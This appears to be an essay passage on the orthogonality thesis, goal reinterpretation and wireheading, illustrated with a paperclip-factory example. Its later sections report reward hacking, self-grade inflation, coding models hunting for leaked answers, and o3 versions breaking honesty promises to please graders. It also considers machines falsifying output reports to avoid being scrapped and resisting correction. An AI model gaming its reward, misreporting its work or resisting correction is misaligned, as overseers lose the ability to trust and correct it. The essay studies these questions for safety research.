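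People's goals also refer to things in their models of the world, many of which they never observe. The essay *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a machine that learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds. If one world contains a genocide in a distant country that the pictures don't show, the person may rank that world as highly as a peaceful one, even though they care very much about the difference.

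Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent's concept is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another agent's model. They consider latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both agents observe, and let Λ be a latent variable in the first agent's model. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

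- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂, or P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from either part alone, or Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature is a good example. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, we could work out the temperature from either of two well-separated regions. Once we know it, we can learn nothing about the detailed motion in one region by studying the detailed motion in the other.

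Suppose a second agent makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explains them with a different latent variable, Λ′, which also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Λ′ must contain enough information to determine Λ, because X₁ and X₂ each reveal Λ, and Λ′ accounts for everything they have in common. They also prove that, without further assumptions, only natural latents have this guarantee. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

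The same reasoning applies when a single agent replaces its old model with a new one. De Blanc's temperature-regulating agent could recover its goal after learning quantum physics, provided the new model makes the same predictions about the relevant measurements. It needn't find atoms in the new model, only whatever determines temperature. This suits many human goals because people typically care about abstract or coarse-grained states and not about the fine detail of the world, as *Causality in the human niche* (2025) notes.

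Paperclips from a single press might have a natural latent too, the shape of the press. We can work out that shape from any one clip, and once we know it, the scratches on one clip don't help us predict the scratches on another. But natural latents don't always exist, and this one would only help the computer find the shared shape in its new model. The computer would still have to decide whether a 20-nanometre clip of that shape counts as a paperclip.

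### Averaging and asking

A designer could instead give the machine a procedure for handling doubt about its goal. Petersen discusses a proposal from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which the machine considers many possible utility functions and weights each by the probability that it is the right one.

This can go badly wrong if one interpretation promises vastly more than the others. Let p be the probability that the shape rule is correct. The steel for one ordinary clip is worth 1 under either rule if the factory computer makes that clip. If it makes tiny clips instead, the steel is worth 3.4 × 10¹⁸ under the shape rule and nothing under the grip rule. It should therefore make tiny clips whenever:

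p × 3.4 × 10¹⁸ > 1

The computer would produce dust even if it thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that the dust was worth anything. The designers could prevent this by scoring each outcome as a share of the most the steel could be worth under each rule. The computer would then make tiny clips only if p were above about one half. But this choice of scale affects what the computer does as much as the choice of rule, and the computer can't discover the right scale by studying steel.

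A machine told to make paperclips could ask its designers whether tiny clips count as paperclips. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues think it wise to make a machine check its interpretation, but see this as only a partial solution. An instruction to check before doing anything a person might not like is itself open to interpretation, and its meaning may shift as the machine learns. They consider having the machine follow directions from carefully defined people moderately promising. However, a flaw in the definition could mislead the machine, and people might exploit a rigid definition to take control of it.

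### A new goal or a clearer one?

Herd and colleagues distinguish two ways learning can change an agent's behaviour. In motivation drift, the agent's preferences change, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the agent's concepts change, so it applies the same goal differently. For example, someone who wants to protect pets may start protecting cows after deciding that cows count as pets.

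Preventing drift in a machine's motivations can make drift in the meaning of its goal worse. Herd and colleagues suggest that people's values often survive a collapse in their beliefs because subgoals come to matter for their own sake. For example, a Christian who helps the poor in order to follow God's word may keep helping them after losing their faith. A machine with a single fixed goal avoids this kind of motivation drift, but it has no other goals to guide it if that one stops making sense.

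Comparing a machine's stored goal before and after an upgrade won't always reveal a change in what the goal means. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) separates a goal's form from its meaning, much as linguists do with sentences. Doubling every number in a utility function changes its form but not its meaning, because the agent's preferences stay the same. An instruction to "count paperclips" can also keep the same wording while the agent starts to count different things.

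Nor does new behaviour always mean a new goal. One of Abel and Ho's examples is a runner who wants to avoid injury, learns that stretching helps, and starts to stretch. A useful test is to hold the facts fixed and ask whether the old goal would have given a different verdict. Applied to the factory computer, it gives these results:

| What the computer does | What has happened |
|---|---|
| It finds that some clips are plastic painted to look like steel, and stops counting them | It has corrected a belief |
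| It learns that steel is made of atoms, and counts the same objects as before | It has translated its goal |
| It decides that 20-nanometre clips count | It has settled a question that its goal left open |
| It stops counting ordinary steel clips, though it has learned nothing new about them | It has changed its goal |

The decision about tiny clips is the hardest to classify. Petersen sees no sharp line between working out what one's final goal is and finding the means to a vaguer one. Totschnig goes further, arguing that a machine that reinterprets its goal is, for practical purposes, deciding for itself what the goal will be. People who say that the goal has stayed the same are right about the wording, but the new interpretation could still lead the computer to turn their cars into dust.

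We can't use the usual argument for goal preservation to predict which rule the computer will choose. The old function gives tiny clips no score, so the computer loses nothing by its present goal whichever rule it adopts. But once it has adopted the shape rule, the argument applies again. By that rule, switching to the grip rule would lose it 3.4 × 10¹⁸ paperclips for every ordinary clip's worth of steel, so it would resist any attempt by its designers to explain what they had meant.

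## Could better understanding show that the goal is not worth pursuing?

Suppose the factory computer has settled exactly what counts as a paperclip. It could still come to think that making them is a poor use of a planet, much as people sometimes give up a career or a feud because it no longer seems worth the trouble. The argument that a capable machine would do this has three premises:

1. There are facts about what is worth doing, and they count against turning everything into paperclips.
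2. A capable enough mind would learn these facts.
3. Learning them would move it strongly enough to change what it does.

The argument needs all three assumptions. If there are no facts about which goals are worth pursuing, the computer can learn what people approve of, but it can't discover that its goal is mistaken. If the facts exist but it never learns them, it keeps pursuing its goal. If it learns them but they don't motivate it, it can explain why paperclips are worthless and still keep making them.

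### Are there facts for it to learn?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists hold that moral claims are meant to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims are meant to report facts, and usually think they express attitudes. Error theorists think moral claims are meant to report facts but never do, like claims about astrological forces. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26 per cent anti-realism.

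Realism alone doesn't establish the first premise. Some realists think that what is good is whatever satisfies a desire we want to have. If that standard applied to the factory computer, and it wanted to keep wanting paperclips, paperclips would be good for it. The argument needs facts that hold regardless of what the machine wants.

The argument also depends on the machine being able to discover independent moral truths. The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that evolution shaped our moral beliefs by favouring those that helped us survive, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched such truths. Some moral realists reply that evolution also gave us general reasoning abilities, which now work well on abstract physics and mathematics.

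*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2023) applies a similar reply to machines. A machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and it would know that a bachelor can't be married. If it can reason its way to truths like these, it would be odd for it to fail only at ethics. Bentham's Bulldog thinks moral realism is about 85 per cent likely to be true, but still puts the orthogonality thesis at close to 50 per cent.

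The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. A mathematical mistake tends to produce a contradiction or a practical failure, such as a collapsed bridge, but a machine can be wrong about what matters without either. One reader replied to the essay that reasoning makes our beliefs more coherent, and that there may be many coherent sets of moral beliefs, most of them false. A machine that started with false moral beliefs might therefore never reach the true set. Bentham's Bulldog answered that reasoning can also reveal new truths, which is the point in dispute.

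A machine might also deliberately avoid moral knowledge if it suspected that studying ethics would weaken its interest in paperclips. Its present goal would give it a reason to refuse, just as Gandhi's gives him a reason to refuse the pill. But it could hardly avoid the subject entirely, because predicting or deceiving people would require knowing what they consider right.

### Does believing that something is good make you want it?

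The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that belief can't move anyone to act without some desire, a view now called the Humean theory of motivation. One argument for it is that beliefs should fit the world, while desires move us to make the world fit them. If there is no milk in the fridge, you are mistaken if you believe there is some, but not if you want some. On this theory, learning what is good would change the factory computer's behaviour only if it already had a relevant desire, such as the desire to do good.

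Anti-Humeans think that a moral belief can motivate someone by itself, or can produce a desire that motivates them. They point out that people who keep a difficult promise usually say they did it because it was right, and don't mention a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) notes that people's reports about their own motives are unreliable, and leaves the dispute unresolved.

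Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's being right. The Humean theory would support it, but the thesis could also be true in any of these cases:

- Moral beliefs do motivate, but the machine has a stronger standing desire for paperclips.
- A mind can be as intelligent as you like without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- The machine's mind is so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire.

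There might be moral facts that necessarily motivate anyone who fully comprehends them. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at prediction and planning yet lack some faculty needed for full comprehension. Such a machine may not be fully rational, but Bostrom accepts this because a machine can be powerful without being fully rational.

Even if moral understanding gave an optimiser a new motive, a stronger desire could outweigh it. Plato, on one well-known reading, held that anyone who knows the good will pursue it over every contrary inclination, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers apparently all reject the idea that moral motivation is ordinarily this strong. Suppose moral study leads a paperclip maximiser to value each human life as much as 1,000 paperclips. It won't kill anyone for the iron in their body, which would make about four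 one-gram clips, but it will still kill anyone whose house stands where it could build a factory, because the factory would make far more than 1,000.

In a 2019 paper on challenges to Omohundro's and Bostrom's theory, Häggström considered how moral knowledge could lead to moral motivation. According to moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. If internalism is true, and there are moral facts that a superintelligence would know, it seems that a superintelligence must be moral.

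Each premise is fairly popular, but fewer people accept both. In the survey that Dung cites, 41 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism. If views on realism and internalism were independent, about 27 per cent would accept both, but Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists, which would make the share lower. Many internalists also limit their claim to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximiser may be neither.

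Dung's main objection works even against the strongest form of internalism. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Internalists don't usually deny that someone could behave like this. They say that when the professor calls lying wrong, it isn't a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because "wrong" here means only "what other people call wrong". This is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict how intelligence affects motives. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, internalism implies only that it didn't genuinely judge killing to be wrong.

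Internalism therefore makes the third premise true but leaves the second unsupported. If a moral judgement has to include a motive, then anyone who makes one is motivated. But we can no longer assume that a capable mind will make moral judgements, because it would need the motive as well as the information.

### Could a machine find its goal invalid?

*Fully Autonomous AI* offers a reason to expect intelligence to affect the motive. Totschnig begins with a version of the argument for goal preservation, which holds that only a higher goal could justify changing a final goal, and by definition no goal is higher than a final one. Two obvious objections are that people do change their ultimate aims and that refusing ever to reconsider an aim looks stupid. Totschnig finds both inconclusive, because a defender can reply that evolution left human aims muddled, or that we shouldn't expect a machine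 to share our sense of what is absurd.

The objection that Totschnig considers decisive is that a general intelligence would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only because it serves some value, and that without one it is "irrelevant and moot". If told to make paperclips, it would therefore ask what they were for, and it would adopt only a goal that seemed valid by the values it recognised. In Totschnig's view, today's machines don't do this because their understanding is too narrow. For example, a self-driving car that can learn only about roads can't learn the point of driving.

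This argument doesn't require moral realism. Totschnig considers four views of where values come from: the objective world, the agent's own reason, its evolution, or its own will. Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever of these views is correct.

The last of these views is the hardest to reconcile with that prediction. If values come from the machine's own will, and it wills nothing except paperclips, then a search for the source of value leads back to paperclips. It is also unclear where justification stops. If every goal must be justified by a value, we can ask what justifies that value. If some values need no further justification, Totschnig needs to explain why the value of paperclips couldn't be one of them.

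Even if the machine agreed that nothing justified its goal, it might keep pursuing it. A person can see that a craving for salt serves no higher purpose and still crave salt. Totschnig's argument works for a machine that wants its goals to be justified, as many people do, but a machine could understand what a justification is without wanting one. A machine that rejected paperclips also might not choose a kinder goal. Totschnig raises this worry, asking how confident we can be that its new principle would include respect for human beings.

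### From coherence to ethics

Petersen, whose argument about useful paperclips appears above, expects a coherent machine to move towards ethics. Some followers of Immanuel Kant go further and think that acting on a consistent policy is enough to make an agent ethical. Petersen doesn't rely on this claim because the philosopher Allan Gibbard objects that it seems possible to imagine a perfectly coherent version of the cruel Roman emperor Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering.

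Petersen instead starts from Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom thought such a man could still be highly intelligent. Street's version makes this harder to accept. Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks Hortense looks more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference. To be a single agent over time, she would have to treat her future selves as partners.

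A program can copy itself, and there may be no fact about which copy is the original, so it is hard to say where its future selves end. Petersen concludes that a superintelligence would see no sharp line between its own later versions and other agents connected to it by a shared purpose. In his argument, this leads it from considering its designers' purposes to considering everyone's, which brings it close to ethical reasoning. Even if its designer were bent on revenge against a former boss, it would weigh her aims against other people's.

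An old objection to basing ethics on concern for one's own future is that I am compensated if I give something up for my own later benefit, but not if I give it up for yours. Petersen replies that copying blurs the boundary between persons too much for it to support this objection.

That may be a good reply to an egoist, but a paperclip maximiser isn't an egoist. It cares about its later selves only because they will make paperclips. It can agree that there is no deep difference between itself and everyone else, and still treat everyone, including itself, as raw material. It also has no conflict like Hortense's, because it wants the same thing every day.

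### How could anything learn a final value?

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, returns to the problem that learning seems to need a standard. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing itself that losing the queen is usually a mistake. It could learn this because it had a further aim, winning, for which it would sacrifice the queen. A final value has no further aim to test it against, so any change to it would be arbitrary, like a change caused by a blow to the head, which we wouldn't call learning.

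Petersen proposes that a final value can be vague, so that an agent learns by filling in the details. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine's goal is to achieve whatever someone has described in a sealed envelope. The goal stays fixed while the machine's beliefs about the contents improve. Scrooge, in *A Christmas Carol*, stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. We could say that he acquired a new final value, or that he always wanted to be happy and found out what happiness involved. Petersen accepts either as learning.

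Petersen again relies on coherence to settle how the details are filled in. A person who wants grapes that are out of reach may look for a ladder or stop wanting grapes, depending on everything else they believe and want. This is like planning the tables at a wedding, where no guest has a fixed seat and the aim is the arrangement that works best overall.

An agent that is free to adjust its wants risks what Petersen calls "thinkful wishing", which is deciding that it wanted the world as it is, whereas wishful thinking is believing that the world is as one wants it. A factory computer that could revise its goal to make its task easier might conclude that it had always wanted exactly as many paperclips as it had.

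Petersen admits that, on this account, maximal coherence is the fixed goal that the agent never learns. An agent can't pursue coherence alone, because it needs other aims to make coherent. Petersen therefore suggests giving a machine several simple values and letting it work out a complex one that balances them.

An invented set of scores, based on a real choice that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa faced between two universities, shows how this might work:

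| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

If research, comfort and culture have weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen thinks that some ways of balancing the values must be better than others, since we worry about getting such decisions wrong. But we can't work out from the scores which weights to use, so the weights are themselves the further standard.

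Petersen calls the choice of which values to give a machine, and in what mixture, the "recipe problem", and warns that with a superintelligence we may get only one attempt. A machine can learn a final value if its designers leave that value partly open, but what it learns will depend on the mixture they give it. A machine whose only goal has always been to make paperclips has no other values to balance against that goal.

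### Does education make people better?

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Aaronson grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a brilliant person can care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it would take some effort to separate intelligence from good aims so completely. He proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" to replace the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and goals as independent, or at right angles. He argues that if the two were unrelated in practice, we couldn't regard education as a means of moral improvement. Yet he believes education has improved people's goals as well as their skills, and helped bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

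Bentham's Bulldog opens with Aaronson's remark about education, but uses it to introduce a stronger claim about what reason requires. The remark itself is about what usually happens, and the evidence for it is about people. It is also consistent with the Humean theory. Someone who already dislikes suffering has a new reason to oppose slavery when they learn how much slaves suffer. A machine that is indifferent to suffering could learn the same fact and get better at predicting revolts without coming to oppose slavery.

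Aaronson also calls the Second World War a test of orthogonality, because the more moral side attracted the better thinkers. But Nazi Germany drove out many of its Jewish scientists, so the side they worked for is weak evidence of how intelligence affects values.

Dung discusses a more specific proposal by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as support. If he is right, a machine that became highly intelligent through learning would probably also acquire moral sensitivity, and engineers couldn't easily remove it without damaging the machine's other abilities.

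Müller and Cannon hold that an intelligent machine could reconsider its goals. Dung replies that being able to reason about morality is different from caring about it. To refute orthogonality, someone would have to show that a mind can't acquire certain abilities unless it has certain final goals. Dung concedes that this is partly an open question. Engineers can train a system to maximise almost any score in a video game, but nobody knows whether an equally wide choice of rewards could produce a machine that handles complex tasks of every kind. Humans may also differ from machines here, so evidence from psychopaths may not apply to machines.

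### If only some minds would change

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. We can grant that there are moral facts and that a superintelligence would know them all, and still have no reason to expect it to stop making paperclips. But a machine with the right motives might stop even if there were no moral facts. For example, if it wanted its users to have what they would choose on reflection, it would stop once it learned that they already had enough paperclips.

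Better understanding could plausibly show some kinds of mind that their goal is not worth pursuing. A machine might already want its goals to be justified, or have several conflicting values. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that a machine that felt pleasure would see that pleasure was more worth pursuing than paperclips, but concedes that a machine might not be conscious.

If learning would change the goals of only some kinds of mind, the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because according to the Alignment Forum's entry it doesn't require every design to suit every goal. But we couldn't predict that capable agents in general keep their goals without knowing which kind of mind people had built.

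Better reasoning might lead an agent to abandon a good goal as well as a bad one. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, a forum essay, argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. It suggests, for example, that people who have thought more about personal identity are more likely to accept that a perfect digital copy of them would be conscious. The essay denies that this makes superintelligences morally good. In a reply, the researcher Wei Dai pointed out that if mature superintelligences can end up with different values, it matters as much as ever which values they have.

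Designers therefore can't count on reflection to correct a machine whose goal they got wrong. Reflection might help if they had already given the machine some concern for people, because learning more about people would then give it reasons to act differently. A machine with no such concern could learn everything the designers know about ethics and use it to negotiate more effectively for what its existing goal requires.

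## Would a capable optimiser cheat its own measure of success?

The factory computer measures its output with a scanner, and it might learn to trip the scanner without making anything. More capable machines should be better at finding such shortcuts, so some people expect a paperclip maximiser to start cheating long before it converts the planet. In a 2018 tweet, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed a "Lebowski theorem", according to which no superintelligent AI will bother with a task that is "harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post that calls the tweet tongue-in-cheek, compares the machine to the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. It also quotes a 1971 novel by Stanisław Lem in which clever machines do a task only if that is easier than getting out of it.

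As an argument, the theorem might go like this:

1. A superintelligent AI tries to get as much reward as it can.
2. It can get reward by doing its task or by altering whatever issues the reward.
3. If altering the source gets at least as much reward for less trouble, the AI will do that.
4. Altering the source is less trouble than turning the universe into paperclips.

Even a machine that doesn't mind hard work may prefer an edit that delivers the signal sooner and more reliably than a project lasting millions of years. The doubtful premise is the first, that the machine's goal is the signal rather than what the signal is supposed to measure.

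### Two machines with the same counter

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the reward areas of rats' brains. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* reports that the rats pressed a lever to stimulate themselves without rest, and would cross an electrified grid to reach it. They lost interest in food and water and died early.

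Suppose two factory computers each have a six-digit counter that starts the day at zero and goes up by one whenever a paperclip passes the scanner. One, the reading machine, aims to get the highest possible number on its counter. The other, the paperclip machine, aims to make as many paperclips as possible and uses the counter to check its progress. Each makes 10,000 paperclips a day, and an observer couldn't tell them apart. Then both learn a command that sets the counter to any number.

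| Option | Counter | Paperclips | Value to the reading machine | Value to the paperclip machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work all day | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Edit the counter and stop | 999,999 | 0 | 999,999 | 0 |

A machine whose goal is a high reading on its paperclip counter edits the counter. If its goal is instead to make paperclips, it leaves the counter alone and may even lock it, because a false reading could make it overlook a jammed press. Omohundro made the same argument about a chess machine that keeps a tally of its wins. The machine can predict that a version of itself that spends its time raising the tally will win fewer games.

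The paperclip machine might still falsify a number to deceive someone else. If its owners would scrap it for making fewer than 9,000 paperclips a day, it could report 10,000 on a bad day while privately tracking the true count. Tampering alone therefore doesn't prove that a machine's goal is the reading itself.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that cheating is the best policy for something like the reading machine. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the machine can always manipulate its measurement to get 1. Honest work yields at most r on average, where r is less than 1. With discount factor γ, manipulating the measurement forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Working honestly for one step and then doing whatever is best is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Cheating immediately is therefore better by at least 1 − r,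 for any γ. The proof doesn't cover the paperclip machine, because it applies only to agents that maximise the reward they observe.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered what idealised learning agents would do if they could control their own senses. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which the agent can program to replace anything it observes. They argued that three of their four agents would use it:

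- The reinforcement-learning agent wants reward, which arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to show the maximum reward.
- The goal-seeking agent wants to reach a goal quickly, but recognises success by its observations. It programs the box to show the right ones.
- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict what it will observe next. It programs the box to produce an easy pattern.
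- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many theories about its environment as possible. It avoids constant use of the box, because observations it has written itself teach it nothing about the world outside.

The reinforcement-learning agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is now its average reward without the box. This threshold is about 67 per cent if r is 0.5 and rises to about 91 per cent if r is 0.9, because an agent that already does well has less to gain.

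The three agents that cheat all have utility functions that depend on their observations or predictions. Even the goal-seeking agent, which sounds most like a paperclip maximiser, might have the goal of seeing a warehouse full of paperclips, which a picture could satisfy. The result doesn't apply to a machine that values paperclips it will never see. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but such an agent would have no particular reason to make paperclips or do anything else its owners wanted.

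### How secure is a goal about the world?

Yampolskiy's survey describes an early program, Eurisko, that came close to wireheading without being very intelligent. Douglas Lenat built it in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own heuristics. One night Eurisko changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. Another time, a rule earned a high rating by listing itself among the rules that had proposed other successful rules. Lenat responded by putting the code that judged success where Eurisko couldn't change it.

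Yampolskiy expects this remedy to work for early systems but, like Goertzel, doubts it would work on a superintelligence. Many researchers thought a superintelligence wouldn't want to cheat. Daniel Dewey, for example, argued that an agent with a well-designed utility function would consider how reliable its sensors are. If it tampered with a sensor, it would remember doing so and stop trusting the reading.

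Yampolskiy still considers the problem unsolved, because no real agent can perfectly predict the results of changing itself. If a machine judged 99 per cent of such changes correctly but made trillions of decisions a second, it would go wrong almost at once. This calculation treats every decision as a risky change to the machine's goal. A machine that knew it made mistakes could leave its goal alone unless it had a very good reason to change it. A mistake also wouldn't necessarily lead to wireheading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that an agent whose goal refers to the world needs an accurate model of the world, but points out that a bad model causes simpler disasters too, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while drying their hair.

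### Learning a goal from a signal

The paperclip machine resists wireheading because its designers managed to write its goal in terms of paperclips. Designers who can't do this may send the machine a reward when they are satisfied and leave it to work out what the reward was for. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would then have an incentive to take control of the reward.

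Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in The Decoder with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and gives it to the machine as a reward. The machine's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one determines its reward, it puts a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.3 and the machine receives 1, its rewards no longer match the box. It then concentrates on controlling what the camera sees.

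Cohen and colleagues make six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the idea that its goal concerns the signal itself.
4. It can test this idea cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough options can probably manage it.
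6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in a contest.

Whether the test is cheap depends on how far ahead the machine looks. Suppose it earns 0.8 a step honestly and would lose one step's reward by testing. It thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the reward follows the camera, in which case it could earn an extra 0.2 on each of the n steps that remain. The test is worth making if:

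0.01 × 0.2 × n > 0.8

The machine should therefore run the test if it has more than 400 steps left. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted agents as a possible safeguard, along with agents that imitate people or avoid risk, but they have concerns about all of them.

The third assumption is the most questionable. The piece of paper shows what determines the reward, but not what the designers meant the reward to report. A machine trying to work out what they meant could dismiss the reading, as a doctor would if a child had held the thermometer against a radiator. Cohen and colleagues point out that the machine may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the designers, and that no observation can refute this. But no observation made today can refute the theory that the designers want paperclips only until 2050, either. The machine has to choose between such theories partly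 on the basis of its initial assumptions, which its designers may be able to influence.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that uses rewards as evidence about the utility function it should have. The design removes the agent's incentive to wirehead by restricting its actions according to what it believes, so designers don't have to list every forbidden action. If a design like this fails, the agent may also stop people from correcting it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds. It finds that it can get more reward by changing its reward function and preventing anyone from correcting it.

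### Did it want the number all along?

On the view of Miller and colleagues mentioned earlier, a machine that edits its counter wanted a high number from the start, since the edit would be a poor choice for a machine that wanted paperclips. That could explain the edit, but so could a false belief or a habit. We could learn more by showing the machine its empty warehouse:

| Why it edited the counter | What it probably does next |
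|---|---|
| It wanted a high number | Keeps editing |
| It thought that raising the number would produce paperclips | Returns to the presses |
| Training had made the command a habit | Keeps editing in familiar situations, whatever is in the warehouse |

Miller and colleagues' diagnosis, that the machine wanted the number, explains the edit if it also predicts other behaviour, for example that the machine will stop engineers from repairing the counter but ignore a fire in the warehouse. A programmer could also confirm the diagnosis in advance by finding that the code maximises a number in memory. If the edit is the only evidence, the diagnosis only restates it.

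The diagnosis also doesn't fit every case. Eurisko revised the standards by which it judged its own rules, so it would be misleading to say it had valued a night without errors all along.

### Reward as a cause of goals

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner challenged the assumption that a model trained with rewards will make reward its goal. In the training methods Turner had in mind, reward only strengthens whatever led to it, so a model can get plenty of reward without aiming for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Turner for the related point that a model needn't even have a concept of reward.

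Suppose the factory computer receives a reward whenever a finished paperclip drops into a bin. It is working with wire and presses when the rewards arrive, so training strengthens its tendency to do that. If it has never edited the counter, training has never strengthened that behaviour. Once it learns that it can edit the counter, it can also foresee that the resulting rewards would turn it into a machine that edits counters instead of making paperclips. It refuses because fewer paperclips would be made, just as Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill because more people would die.

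Turner argues that training can favour machines that get reward without producing machines that want it. Evolution favoured our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet few people have that as their main goal. Training also favours anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as wanting to see paperclips in the bin.

Turner's argument leaves several ways for a machine to become a reward-seeker. It might edit the counter by chance before it can foresee the consequences, and training would then strengthen the habit. Some tasks also require a machine to pursue a score deliberately. If it has 50 attempts to master an unfamiliar video game, it must find out what raises the score and then do it. Language models learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen any tendency they already have to think about reward. Turner now considers reward-seeking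 more likely for this reason, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to make reward a system's main goal.

### Cheating in current systems

Most of the evidence from current systems concerns reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as the special case in which a system manipulates the measurement itself.

Researchers trained two small language models on three tasks and had them grade their own answers. When the grade determined the reward, one model soon received an average reward of about 0.95 for summaries that scored about 0.05 on an outside measure. Its summaries scored about 0.20 when the outside measure determined the reward. Some of the inflation came from ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, the models' grades were too high by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they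 had no effect on it. The experiment shows that training can produce wireheading, but it doesn't show that the models wanted high grades. Training could have strengthened a habit of giving high grades, as Turner's account would predict.

A system may also cheat when doing the task would earn it more reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studied simple reinforcement learners that could relieve their own simulated needs for a strictly limited reward. In both tasks, they relieved their needs and left the task undone, although solving it was the best policy in every setting the researchers checked. A modest penalty for resetting the need signal got them to do the task again. Bach's argument is about machines clever enough to find the best shortcut, whereas these learners would have got more reward if they had been cleverer.

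Larger models take shortcuts too. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models scored well on visible measures but poorly on hidden safety objectives, even without training on those tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models problems in an environment where they couldn't find the answers. Nearly every model still searched for an existing solution, especially on the hardest problems. This resembles the Lebowski theorem, but the models were looking for answers to submit. Gui attributes the searches to a shortcut the models learned in training environments where answers had leaked.

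Højmark and colleagues tested more directly whether models act on what they believe will earn reward. They trained copies of the same model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what its grader rewarded, then compared the copies' behaviour. The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. In one test, a model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

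| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what its grader rewards. But the test doesn't show whether the model seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other goal, or whether it would overwrite a reward counter if it could.

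### Would a wireheading machine be harmless?

A machine with a perfect score that still aims for a high reading tomorrow has to keep the counter working and stop people from resetting it. It might leave everyone alone, as the beach in the Lebowski picture suggests, if it made itself indifferent to everything, including its own survival.

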